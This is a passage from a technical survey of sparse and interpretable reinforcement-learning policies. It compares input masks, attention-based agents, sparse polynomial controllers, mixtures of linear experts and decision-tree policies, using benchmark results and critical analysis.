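| DrQ | 891 | 763 | 179 | 297 |
| SVEA | 875 | 845 | 481 | 363 |
| Saliency-guided Q-networks | 789 | 778 | 626 | 473 |
| MaDi | 865 | 863 | 664 | 459 |

MaDi had the best average with both kinds of video and lost little on plain backgrounds. With hard videos, it clearly beat saliency-guided Q-networks on both pole tasks and on standing, but it scored lower than they did on walking (504 against 718) and on spinning an object with a robotic finger (358 against 554).

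The masker does very little without the photographs. It raised the hard-video average from 175 to 183 when added to plain SAC, and from 481 to 664 when added to SVEA. MaDi averaged only 156 when a randomly initialized convolutional layer, rather than photographs, altered the training images. A third technique, which uses color thresholds set by hand for each task, brought the average to 751 but sometimes produced completely black masks. The masker learns to hide whatever varies in the training images without affecting the return, so the designer's choice of alterations largely determines what it hides.

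Grooten and colleagues call a pixel a distraction in a given state if changing that pixel alone, to any value, would leave the optimal policy and its value the same. From this they infer that an agent can safely mask distractions. The inference holds for masking a single pixel but not for masking all of them together. Changing one pixel on a robot's leg rarely matters, because the neighboring pixels still show the leg, but hiding every such pixel would hide the leg.

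The critic's loss also affects what the masks show, because it favors pixels that help predict the return, and these don't always determine the action. In a game that displays the number of lives left, for example, that number affects the expected return even when it doesn't change the best move.

The method also worked on a real robot arm with a camera at its tip. The arm learned to move the camera towards a red circle on a white monitor, and Grooten and colleagues then tested it with videos playing on the monitor. Near the end of each test episode, MaDi earned 0.74 per step, compared with 0.47 for SVEA and 0.32 for SAC. It earned 1.95 on the white background, so the videos still reduced its reward by more than half. The masks were subtle and dimmed less of the image than in simulation, perhaps because knowing where the whole screen is helps the arm. The test was fairly easy because nothing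 in the background looked like the target. The reward came from counting red pixels, so the researchers chose videos with no strong reds.

### Masks from depth, and a mask that stays the same

MaDi's masker must compute its mask from the same altered image it is meant to clean up. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the mask from a depth image, then multiplies the ordinary color image by it. A depth image records the distance to each point in view, so new colors and textures leave it unchanged. The masker's last step clips its values to between 0 and 1, so a pixel can reach exactly zero, whereas the S-shaped curve in SSINet and MaDi only approaches zero. As in MaDi, the critic's loss trains the masker, and there is no penalty on the mask's size.

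Pham and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, including lifting a cube and opening a door, and tested it with changed textures, colors and lighting. DeGuV's average return was 311, compared with 200 for MaDi, 196 for SVEA and 168 for saliency-guided Q-networks. In the hardest setting, DeGuV kept 80% of its training performance, while MaDi kept 25%. In one example from the lifting task, DeGuV's mask left 16% of the image visible in both the easy and the hard setting, while MaDi's left 76% visible in the easy setting and 54% in the hard one.

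DeGuV's result may not come from the mask alone, because the method also uses contrastive learning, which trains the image-processing layers to give similar outputs for the clean and altered versions of a frame. CURL, a baseline that uses contrastive learning without a mask, averaged only 164, so contrastive learning alone does not explain the result. If the task were to lift the red cube and leave an otherwise identical blue one, the two would look the same in the depth image, and the mask could not use color to hide the wrong one. Pham and colleagues also ran the policy on a real arm without further training. The masked images resembled those from simulation, but the paper gives no success rate.

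*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) trains a robot by imitation, without a reward. The only loss is the squared difference between the robot's actions and those of a human demonstrator. The state s is a list of features, such as the robot's position and the outlines of the objects on the table. The policy takes Ms as input, where M is a square matrix of learned weights. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1, so giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others. Parekh and colleagues expect this constraint to favor features that reliably explain the demonstrator's actions. In their simulations, the weight was concentrated on the robot, the target and the object to be moved.

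The rule does not guarantee that outcome. M has one row per feature, so each row could put almost all its weight on a different feature, and the policy would still receive all of them. Small weights can also hurt performance. Every method's performance fell by at least 45% when the simulated table and lighting changed, and Parekh and colleagues suspect that their own method suffered because some image features kept small nonzero weights. Their figures for its advantage are inconsistent. The abstract gives an improvement of at least 30% over the baselines in changed surroundings, while the introduction gives about 9% higher success.

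Unlike the other masks in this section, M is the same in every state. Parekh and colleagues chose a fixed mask because a mask computed from the state gives irrelevant features another way to influence the policy. A fixed mask suits a list in which each entry always describes the same object, but not raw pixels.

### ASAP: from single decisions to a whole policy

When each step has its own mask, there are soon too many to read. A single Cart-Pole episode can produce 500, and a reader would not know which ones matter. *ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) therefore groups a trained agent's states so that those in each group share roughly the same mask.

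The agent stays unchanged, while one network assigns each state to a group and a second turns the group into a mask g. The loss has three parts. The first keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were before masking, and the second is an L1 penalty on g. The third pushes each state firmly into one group but discourages putting all states in the same group.

ASAP works on short lists of readings, where multiplying by zero causes trouble. In the two-sensor braking controller, which brakes when 0.6v − 0.2d > 1, multiplying the gap d by zero would not remove the gap. It would tell the controller that the gap is zero metres, and the car would brake at any speed above about 1.7 metres per second. Bekkemoen and Langseth instead blend each reading with its value in a baseline state b:

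ŝ = g ⊙ s + (1 − g) ⊙ b.

They use the start of the episode as the baseline b. In Mountain Car, where the agent has to rock a car out of a valley, b is the car standing still at the bottom. In one of the five groups, the policy accelerates left based on velocity alone. In another, both mask values are near zero because the policy acts as it would at the start, so swapping in the starting values changes nothing. Near-zero values therefore don't mean that the policy needs no information there. A different baseline could give different masks.

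In Flappy Bird, a bird flaps to pass through gaps between pipes. The game has 12 inputs, and ASAP sorted its states into 11 groups. The agent flaps mainly in two of them. In one of these, the mask gives most weight to the position of the next pipe, especially its lower edge, and almost none to the bird's vertical speed. The summary also includes a diagram of how often the agent moves from one group to another.

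Masking the inputs this way left the average return in Flappy Bird at 492, compared with 480 without masks. Masks from three standard attribution methods reduced it to below 14, though only ASAP had trained for this test. Bekkemoen and Langseth then replaced the policy with a single action for each group. The resulting policy averaged 458 in Flappy Bird and the full 500 in Cart-Pole, but it did worse than the original in Mountain Car, averaging −133 compared with −114. The groups therefore capture much of what these agents do. But a neural network still assigns each state to a group, and the researchers chose the number of groups by inspecting several runs. They did not test whether the summaries help people.

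### When the hidden pixels matter

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment to Focus* against masking an image by keeping only the robot and blacking out the rest. They study latent action models, which learn from videos that do not record the actions. Such a model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a small set of labeled examples later links the codes to real actions. If the background moves, the code includes that movement too.

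Fechner and colleagues use an existing segmentation model to find the agent's pixels, but they apply the mask to the loss instead of the input. The model being trained receives the whole frame, and only its errors on the agent's pixels count toward the loss. Blacking out everything else in the input would remove the cup that a gripper is reaching for, or the ground under a running robot. A saliency map for their simulated cheetah highlighted its body and the strip of ground it touched, which lay outside the mask.

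But when they blacked out the input, the codes matched the true actions about as well as before. Fechner and colleagues attribute this to their choice of tasks, in which the agent's motion comes almost entirely from its own body. They expect a different result for someone riding an escalator or an electric scooter, but they did not test this. The danger is also smaller for a masker like MaDi's, since hiding ground that helps predict the return would increase the critic's error.

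*Masked IRL* (2025) describes a similar concern in a method that learns a reward function from demonstrations and language. Setting inputs to zero makes the model very sensitive to errors in the mask, because one wrong entry deletes a useful input. The method instead adds random noise to each input that the mask marks as irrelevant and penalizes any resulting change in the computed reward. Because the input stays available, the model can still learn from the demonstrations to use it if the mask wrongly marks it as irrelevant.

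## Attention that reads only part of the scene

A masking network like MaDi's processes the whole image and selects which parts to hide before the image reaches the policy. Attention makes this selection inside the policy, as one step in computing the action.

### Queries, keys and weights

An attention layer works on tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that describes one part of the input, such as one area of the screen. The layer computes two further lists from each token: a key, which serves to find the token, and a value, which holds the information the token can pass on. A query is a list as long as a key, and it specifies what to look for. In the version from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer network, the layer multiplies the query q with each key k entry by entry, adds the products, and turns the results into attention weights:

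wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of a key. The output is the weighted sum of the values, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … In self-attention, every token supplies its own query, so each token collects information from all the others.

Suppose three areas of a screen have scores (q·k/√d) of 4, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the output is almost entirely the first area's value. Ordinary attention is a soft mask because no weight is ever exactly zero, and small weights can add up. If one area scores 4 and 539 others score 0, the first area gets only 9% of the total weight. It would still be by far the brightest spot on a picture of the weights, and a person would probably think it explained the action.

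### Mott and colleagues: queries from memory

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent that can see the game only through attention. Convolutional layers with a memory turn each frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations, each with a key and a value. At each step, an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, produces four queries from its previous state. Each query returns one weighted sum of the grid's values. The LSTM computes the next action from these four sums, the queries, and the previous action and reward. The whole calculation is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can train it.

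A weighted sum does not record where its contents came from. Mott and colleagues therefore attach a fixed location code to every key and value. A query can then search for a kind of object anywhere on the screen, or read whatever is at a particular place. In the racing game Enduro, one query mostly followed the player's car and the score, while another attended to a spot just ahead of the car. The agent used similar "trip wires" in Breakout, where its attention settled on a point in the ball's path and the paddle moved once the ball got there. In Ms. Pacman, the attention ran along the corridors the player might take next.

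To check that the agent responds to what it attends to, the researchers pasted a picture of an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only a picture, so the shot did not remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

Over 57 games, the attention agent had a median score of 407%, compared with 285% for a deeper network without attention, on a scale where 100% is human level. The difference between the two varied widely by game. The attention agent scored far higher in Seaquest (547% against 9%) but far lower in Chopper Command (12% against 5,885%).

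On seven of the games, Mott and colleagues also tested learned queries that stayed the same at every step. The median score fell from 541% to 275%. They report a significant drop on six of the seven games, but their table supports only five. The two versions scored the same in Enduro, and in Seaquest the constant queries scored 1,436% while the changing queries scored 28%. The design that scored 28% here reached 547% in the main experiment, so a single score from this comparison does not mean much.

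When the researchers deleted every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one, the agent scored between 88% and 116% of its original score on four games, so the many small weights in its soft attention mattered little there. The attention maps still show locations on the internal grid, not pixels. Since the layers that compute the grid are convolutional and have a memory, the value at one location can contain information from neighboring parts of the screen and from earlier frames.

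### AttentionAgent: ten patches and their positions

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, make the selection hard. Their AttentionAgent chooses an action in five steps:

1. Shrink the screen to 96 × 96 pixels and cut it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels.
2. Compute a query and a key for each patch, and from these a table of 529 × 529 attention weights. Each row holds the weights that one patch gives to all the patches, and adds up to 1.
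3. Add up each column. The total is that patch's importance.
4. Keep the ten patches with the highest totals.
5. Pass the coordinates of their centers, 20 numbers in all, to an LSTM with 16 units, which outputs the action.

The ten patches cover at most 490 of the 9,216 pixels, or about 5%. Their colors are not used after step 4, so the controller receives only their positions. It can drive a car with these because the selection is consistent. If the selected patches always lie on the edge of the road, their coordinates show where the road goes. The complete agent has 3,667 parameters, compared with 445,955 for a PPO agent that Tang and colleagues tested it against.

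As with other hard choices, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a slight change in a parameter usually leaves the same ten patches at the top of the list. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identify sorting and cutting the list as the obstacle. Tang, Nguyen and Ha therefore trained the agent by evolution, using CMA-ES. This algorithm draws 256 random sets of parameters, plays several episodes with each, and then shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution towards the sets with the highest returns. It uses only the returns, so the steps in between need not be smooth.

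CMA-ES records how each pair of parameters varies together. This takes about 6.7 million numbers for AttentionAgent but would take about 100 billion for the PPO agent, so the method depends on the network being tiny. It also needs a lot of experience. Each round of training on the driving task took 256 × 16 = 4,096 episodes, and the agent needed hundreds of rounds.

Some methods select the top k items and still keep the gradient. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a "semi-hard" way to select objects, which limits the influence of everything outside the top k but lets training adjust the objects' relative weights. This works when the network later uses those weights, but AttentionAgent discards them and keeps only coordinates.

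Tang and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks. In CarRacing, which is viewed from above, the agent steers a car around a random track. It averaged 914 over 100 episodes, above the 900 needed to solve the task, while the PPO agent averaged 865. In DoomTakeCover, the agent moves left or right to dodge fireballs and earns a point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. It averaged 1,125, well above the 750 needed to solve the task, although the standard deviation was 589.

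They then changed the scenery without retraining the agents. AttentionAgent's CarRacing average fell to 866 with new colors for the road and grass, 900 with black bars at the sides of the screen, and 898 with a red blob beside the track. The PPO agent fell to 505 with the new colors and 615 with the bars, but the blob did not hurt it. In DoomTakeCover, AttentionAgent scored 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with a different floor, and 1,035 with a floating sign in view. An agent that acts on a compressed version of the whole image dropped from 959 to below 250 in all three cases.

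The researchers admit that they picked changes that suit attention-based methods. They changed the shade of the road but left the other things the agent has to watch, such as the fireballs, as they were. The agent failed under other changes. When they drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake one. When they replaced the grass with online videos, it attended to a cat. With random noise in place of the grass, its average score was −58.

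An agent trained from scratch on the noisy version did learn to drive, with an average score of 577, but all ten of its patches lay on the noise. According to Tang and Ha, it appears to estimate where the lane is from the number of patches to its left and right. The patches are still the policy's real input, but they mark areas off the road, so anyone who assumes they mark the road itself would misread the pictures.

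Attention can work even when the background moves. *TaskSense* (2026) adds a learned random attention map, on an 8 × 8 grid, to a world model, which is a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. One of its extra training objectives is to work out which action the agent took, which favors the parts of the image the agent controls. It matched the standard world-model agent DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds and was substantially more robust when natural images moved behind the robot.

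How AttentionAgent uses its patches is also somewhat uncertain. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) replaced the 529 patches with about a dozen regions of uniform color per frame and passed on the center of only one. They trained both this design and the original with an eighth of the original's training budget. The single-region design scored higher in CarRacing (910 against 889) and about the same in DoomTakeCover (931 against 959).

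In DoomTakeCover, the agent that Pinto and Tavares evolved followed the rightmost monster, ignored the fireballs and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the agent's current position. AttentionAgent attended to fireballs and walls but did no better, so Pinto and Tavares suspect that it also relies mainly on the rhythm. If so, the white patches on the fireballs have little to do with its actions, even though they look like an explanation. Nobody would notice this from the pictures alone, and they did not test it on the original agent. A version that passed on ten regions scored 1,193 and seemed to respond more to the fireballs.

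Even without that doubt, the ten patches are sparse only in the sense of the equation π(s) = π(φ(s)). All 529 patches affect which ten the controller gets, because each contributes a row of weights to the totals.

### Gates on the links between tokens

Horsch and colleagues' Sparse Masked Attention policies also use hard choices, but apply them to the links between tokens. Convolutional layers turn the screen into a grid of tokens, attention layers pass information between them, and a last layer aggregates them into the vector that determines the action. Every link from one token to another has a gate that is either open or closed. The straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax allows the gates to be trained by gradient descent instead of evolution.

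Closing a link between two tokens does not necessarily stop information from passing between them. If token 3 cannot read token 1 directly, it may still get token 1's contents through token 2 in the next layer. To track these indirect paths, Horsch and colleagues borrow the path matrix from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024). SPARTAN is a model that predicts how the objects in a scene will move, not a policy, and its gates are supposed to show which objects affect which. The gate for token i reading token j is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is token i's query and kⱼ is token j's key.

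Let A₁ be the table of gates in the first layer, with a 1 in row i and column j if token i reads token j, and let A₂ be the same for the second layer. The path matrix is

Ā = (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I).

The entry of Ā in row i and column j is the number of routes by which information can get from token j to token i. If it is 1 or more, token j counts as a cause of token i. The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is included because transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A token's contents therefore carry forward even if all its gates are closed.

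Lei and colleagues argue that ignoring the small weights in soft attention can keep the wrong links and delete the right one. A network can predict well as long as the true cause has some weight, and nothing in its training stops other tokens from having more. On a version of Pong, SPARTAN's links differed from the true ones in 1.5 places on average, compared with 6.4 for soft attention with a cutoff, even though the researchers used the true links to pick the best possible cutoff. Both networks predicted about equally well. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) has since reused the path matrix and its penalty to learn which parameters affect which parts of a system.

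SPARTAN removes as many paths as it can while matching the prediction error of a fully connected network. Horsch and colleagues instead fix in advance the fraction α of all possible paths that the policy may use, and add a loss term to enforce it. They usually set α = 0.05.

### Few paths can still mean many inputs

A 5% limit does not mean that a policy reads only 5% of the screen, as a network with four tokens can show.

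Suppose a network processes four input tokens with two attention layers followed by an aggregation layer, and only the second attention layer has a residual connection. Information from each input token can pass through the first layer in four ways, because any of the four tokens can attend to it. It can then pass through the second layer in five ways, four through attention links and one through the residual connection, and from there it has one way to the output. This gives 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 possible paths.

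Now open only the gates in the first layer through which each token reads itself. Close every gate in the second layer, so that only the residual connection is left, and let the aggregation layer read all four tokens. One path is open for each input:

- token 1 → token 1 → token 1 → output
- token 2 → token 2 → token 2 → output
- token 3 → token 3 → token 3 → output
- token 4 → token 4 → token 4 → output

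The policy uses 4 of 80 paths, or 5%, and reads every input. With residual connections around both attention layers, as in SPARTAN's formula, there are 100 possible paths. Four of them, or 4%, remain open even when every attention gate is closed, and the policy still reads every input.

Conversely, if all four tokens read only token 1 in the first layer and everything after that is open, the action depends on a single input, but that input has 4 × 5 = 20 paths to the output, or 25% of the total. A 5% limit would forbid this policy and allow the one that reads every input.

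The limit becomes looser as the grid grows. With 64 tokens, the same network has 64 × 64 × 65 = 266,240 possible paths, and 5% of them is 13,312. Connecting every input takes only 64 paths. So α limits how much the tokens can mix, and any input sparsity has to come from training within that limit.

A policy reads an input at a given step if at least one open path connects that input to the output. The input's value in the effective mask is min(1, number of open paths), so it is 1 whether one path or all of them are open. Penalizing the sum of these mask values would target input sparsity directly, but it is harder to train because the mask value doesn't register partial progress. If an input has 20 open paths, closing one lowers the path count, but the mask value stays at 1 until all 20 are closed.

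Even a path count of zero does not rule out all influence. In the attention formula that Lei and colleagues give, the gates appear in the numerator but not the denominator, so a closed gate removes a token's value from the sum, but the token's key still affects the other weights. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 1 and 0, closing the gate on the second area leaves the first with a weight of 0.94, while removing the second area entirely would raise that weight to 0.98. The effect is small here, and it would disappear if the denominator also left out closed links. Whether the gate closes would still depend on the token's key.

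### Why a mask over pairs might carry over to new levels

Horsch and colleagues object to masks like MaDi's because the masking network is itself a learned function of the whole image. On an unfamiliar image, the network may hide the wrong things and give the policy a bad input, however well the policy has learned to act.

Gating links is easier because each gate compares just two tokens, and the network applies the same comparison to every pair. Suppose a game's screen has 64 squares, each showing one of ten kinds of object. There are 10⁶⁴ possible screens, so nearly every new level is unfamiliar as a whole. But there are only 640 combinations of object and square, and about 400,000 pairs of these combinations. Training will have covered a good part of these pairs. If the policy has learned that the agent's token should read an enemy two squares away but not one on the far side of the screen,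 that rule applies in the next level too.

The argument is plausible, though strongest for the first attention layer. After that, each token already contains information from other tokens, so a gate in the second layer compares mixtures. Keeping the first layer sparse limits this mixing, but the convolutional layers also mix information before any gate applies. Horsch and colleagues caution that the method may not suit tasks whose important features are spread over the whole image.

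### Results on Procgen

Horsch and colleagues tested their agents on ten of the 16 video games in Procgen, which generate their levels at random. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) designed the benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with new levels. They found severe overfitting, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Horsch and colleagues trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, as the benchmark recommends for its easy setting, and repeated every training run with ten random seeds.

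The table gives the average returns on unseen levels. "Dense attention" is the same kind of policy without gates, and "input mask" adds a learned mask in front of it.

| Game | Convolutional network | Dense attention | Input mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Bigfish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
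| Starpilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 |
| Fruitbot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 |
| Coinrun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |

Sparse masked attention had the highest average in nine of the ten games. In the other, Coinrun, its average differed from that of a plain convolutional network by less than the standard error. The input mask did worse than no mask in six games.

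Horsch and colleagues closely examined two games, Dodgeball and Maze. Return nearly tripled in Dodgeball, where the agent has to avoid walls, enemies and the balls they throw, and most of the screen is irrelevant at any moment. It rose by about a tenth in Maze, where the agent needs most of the layout to find the way out. This difference is what one would expect if sparsity helps by removing irrelevant detail.

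The returns on the training levels complicate that explanation. In Dodgeball, the dense policy earned only 5.33 on those levels, while the sparse policy earned 13.24. In Chaser, the returns were 3.19 and 9.33. Most of the sparse policy's advantage was therefore already present on the training levels, and the gates seem to have made the network much easier to train. There was still some benefit for generalization. In Dodgeball, the sparse policy kept 83% of its training return on new levels, compared with 72% for the dense policy.

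The same figures weaken the case against input masks. In Dodgeball, the policy with the masking network earned 6.81 on the training levels, about half of what the sparse policy earned, and kept 71% of that on new levels, almost the same share as the dense policy. If the masking network failed mainly on unfamiliar screens, its policy should have done well in training and then dropped sharply on new levels.

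In Maze, the sparse policy's return was 9.77 on the 200 training mazes and fell by almost half on new ones, so sparse gates did not prevent overfitting. The convolutional network's return fell similarly, from 9.26 to 4.69. The dense attention policy lost less only because it had learned less in training, where its return was 5.78.

Heist allows a fairer comparison with the convolutional network because both models did reasonably well in training, where the convolutional network scored 7.41 and sparse attention scored 8.36. On new levels, their scores fell to 1.98 and 4.12. In the other games, the convolutional scores may reflect this particular network more than convolutional networks in general. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small convolutional network almost completely failed to train on Procgen while larger ones did well, and Horsch and colleagues accept that tuning for each game might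 narrow the gaps.

They also varied α. In Dodgeball, every degree of sparsity they tried beat the dense policy on new levels, while in Maze the choice made little difference. Attention maps on example screens fit their account. In Dodgeball, the sparse policy attended to the agent's immediate surroundings on a training level and to the areas the agent was facing on an unseen level. The policy with an input mask attended to the surroundings on both levels, but on the unseen one it also attended to other parts of the screen that had no obvious use. There is no rule yet for choosing α in a new game, although a wide range of values worked in the games they tested.

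## Policies written as a few terms, rules or simple controllers

Masks and attention reduce the number of inputs, but a neural network usually still turns those inputs into an action. Other methods replace that network with a short formula or a short set of yes-or-no questions, so a person with a calculator can work out what the policy will do.

### Polynomials with few terms

Suppose a cart has to stay at a mark on a track. Its state has two variables, its distance x from the mark and its velocity v. A polynomial of degree two in these variables has six possible terms: 1, x, v, x², xv and v². After training, the force on the cart might be

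0.02 − 1.9x − 1.2v + 0.05x² − 0.03xv + 0.04v².

At x = 0.5 and v = −0.2, the force is −0.67. Removing four of the terms leaves

−1.9x − 1.2v,

which gives −0.71 in the same state. The shorter formula is easy to understand: it pushes the cart back in proportion to its distance and brakes in proportion to its speed. It also treats left and right alike, which the longer formula does not quite do.

Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies*, train policies of this kind with TD3. They multiply each coefficient by a gate of the type that Louizos and colleagues designed. The critics remain neural networks, because the expected return may be too complicated for a short formula and the finished policy doesn't use them. The policy's loss is, on average,

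−Q(s, π(s)) + λ × (expected number of open gates).

The paper sets λ = 0.0005, so a term is worth keeping if it raises the critic's estimate by more than 0.0005. A larger λ gives a shorter formula but may lower the return.

Their first test was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves such as those in a flame front. Eight sensors measure the wave and eight actuators push on it, and the goal is to flatten it with little effort. A ninth input, μ, changes the equation from one episode to the next. Nine inputs give 220 terms of degree three or less, so the eight actions have 1,760 coefficients in all. The learned formula for the fourth actuator was

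a₄ = tanh(−7.524m₄ + 0.226m₃² − 2.128m₃m₇ − 2.659m₈μ − 0.691m₁μ² − 0.317μ³),

where m₁ to m₈ are the sensor readings and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.

Only six of the 220 terms are left, but they use six of the nine inputs, so a formula with few terms can still use most of its inputs. The first term pushes against the wave at the actuator's own sensor. Botteghi and Fasel take m₁ as a sign that the actuator also needs information from farther away. This is easy to check because the whole policy fits on one line. Since μ is never larger than 0.25, the m₁ term is at most 0.043m₁ in size, compared with 7.524m₄. The m₃m₇ term is better evidence because it does not shrink with μ.

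Over four training runs, the sparse polynomials got higher rewards than dense TD3 networks, including with new values of μ and with noisy sensors. They also did better on a second equation, which describes how a substance drifts, spreads and reacts. In one example per equation, with parameters outside the training range, polynomials with an L1 penalty did about as well as those with gates, and both did far better than the networks.

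A later comparison, *HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable. It tested polynomials of degree two against four kinds of dense agent. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the polynomials' average training reward was −186, compared with −208 for dense TD3, but the standard deviations were 67 and 49, so the difference means little. The advantage was clearer when the agent steered a particle through a swirling flow (−69.0 against −76.5, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 5.5). The polynomials also used a learning rate about three times as high as the dense policy's, so sparsity may not explain all of the advantage.

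The other three dense agents did much better on both tasks. SUNRISE, which combines five SAC agents, scored −143 and −49. HypeRL, in which a second network generates the policy's weights at every step, scored −70 and −34. HypEMBER combines the two ideas and scored −83 and −29. The sparse polynomials did at least as well as the network they replaced, but worse than the three more elaborate agents.

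On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the polynomials' coefficients for μ were close to zero, so wrong values of μ hardly affected the policy. Its rewards, however, were mediocre and varied widely. In the flow task, the polynomial policy tolerated sensor noise of up to 20% of the signal, while dense TD3 got steadily worse from 5% onward.

The number of candidate terms limits the method. There are (n + d)!/(n! d!) terms of degree d or less for n inputs. Humanoid's 376 inputs would give about nine million terms for each action at degree three, and an 84 × 84 game screen would give about 25 million even at degree two.

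### One simple controller at a time

A single linear formula may be too simple for a walking robot, which has to react differently depending on whether a foot is on the ground or in the air. *SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the policy eight linear formulas, called experts, and uses one per step. A linear router scores each expert from the current state, and the expert with the highest score sets the whole action.

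SAC trains the router and the experts together, again with neural critics. Before picking the winner, the router converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each share depends on all eight scores, so every update can adjust the whole router, not just the winner's weights. Extra loss terms discourage uneven use, since otherwise the router might use only a few experts. After training, Vincze and colleagues fit small decision trees to the router's choices to make it easier to see when each expert acts.

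The table gives average returns on six MuJoCo tasks. The small SAC network has about as many parameters as SMOSE uses for one action, and the large SAC network has about 70,000 or more.

| Task | Best other interpretable policy | SMOSE | Small SAC network | Large SAC network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 1,090 | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,005 | 2,816 | 3,076 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 2,211 | 3,245 | 4,163 | 5,255 |
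| HalfCheetah | 6,389 | 7,310 | 7,214 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −58.5 | −5.5 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 280 | 45 | 59 | 69 |

SMOSE beat the other interpretable policies on every task except Swimmer. Most of those policies were small programs found by evolutionary search, whose scores Vincze and colleagues read off plots in earlier papers. One competitor has the same mean and standard deviation on Ant as on HalfCheetah, which looks like a copying error. The large dense network did better than SMOSE on five tasks, by a wide margin on Ant and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, every agent trained with SAC scored below 75 while the evolved programs reached 280, so SMOSE's low score there may be due more to the training algorithm than to its linear experts.

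In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. With 11 inputs, eight scores and two joint torques, working out an action takes 110 multiplications. The large weights are nearly all on four inputs: the target's two coordinates and the fingertip's offset from it in each direction. Vincze and colleagues print only the large weights, which gives formulas such as

first torque ≈ 3.6 × (target's x) − 2.2 × (offset in x),
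second torque ≈ 4.4 × (offset in y).

The experts' formulas are easy to calculate but can be easy to misread, and it is still hard to say what each expert is for. Vincze and colleagues describe several as moving the fingertip away from the target, and suggest that one of these builds momentum for later steps. But the printed formulas leave out the arm's angles, and the direction in which a torque moves the fingertip depends on them. The same torque at the shoulder raises the fingertip when the arm points right and lowers it when the arm points left. For another expert, two signs in the printed formula are the opposite of those in the plotted weights.

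### Trees that ask a few questions

A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each step until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. A tree of depth three has up to seven comparisons and eight leaves, and any one action depends on at most three of those comparisons. A tree of depth 20 could have a million leaves, but an action would still depend on at most 20 comparisons. A single action may therefore be easy to explain even when the tree is too large for anyone to read in full.

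Trees have an advantage over most state-dependent masks. A tree reads only the inputs along one branch, and those inputs determine both the branch and the action, so changing any other input at that step would have no effect. In AttentionAgent, by contrast, all 529 patches affect which ten reach the controller.

A decision tree's hard thresholds give no useful gradient, so some methods train a soft tree, which sends each state down every branch in different proportions. Rounding it to a hard tree afterward often lowers the return. Interpretable continuous control trees avoid this by acting with the hard tree throughout training and using the soft one only for gradients. *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), adds a gate to each branching test so that training can remove the test. The resulting trees had as few as one to three leaves. Each leaf holds a linear formula,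 so a tree with one leaf is just that formula. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the trees earned returns between 130 and 285, compared with 287 for a neural network.

If the environment is small and all its transition probabilities are known, a solver can search for the best tree directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) formulates this search as a mixed-integer linear program, which maximizes the return under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. Some variables represent how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the constraints allow only actions that the tree would choose. Given enough time, the solver proves that no better tree of that size exists. Trees with seven questions came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of 13 environments.

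The program gets much harder to solve as the number of states grows. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into rounds. Each round fixes the current estimate of every state's value, looks for the tree that chooses the best actions under that estimate, and then updates the values. Within a round, the states no longer depend on each other, so the search only has to branch on the tree's questions and leaves.

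One experiment compared SPOT with Vos and Verwer's method on nine tasks, using trees of depth three and an hour of computing. When SPOT started from a tree that the older method had found in five minutes, it did better on five tasks, equally well on one and worse on three. The largest gain was on a network protocol task, where the normalized return rose from 0.05 to 0.64. The proof that SPOT converges to an optimal policy applies only if a tree of the chosen size can represent one.

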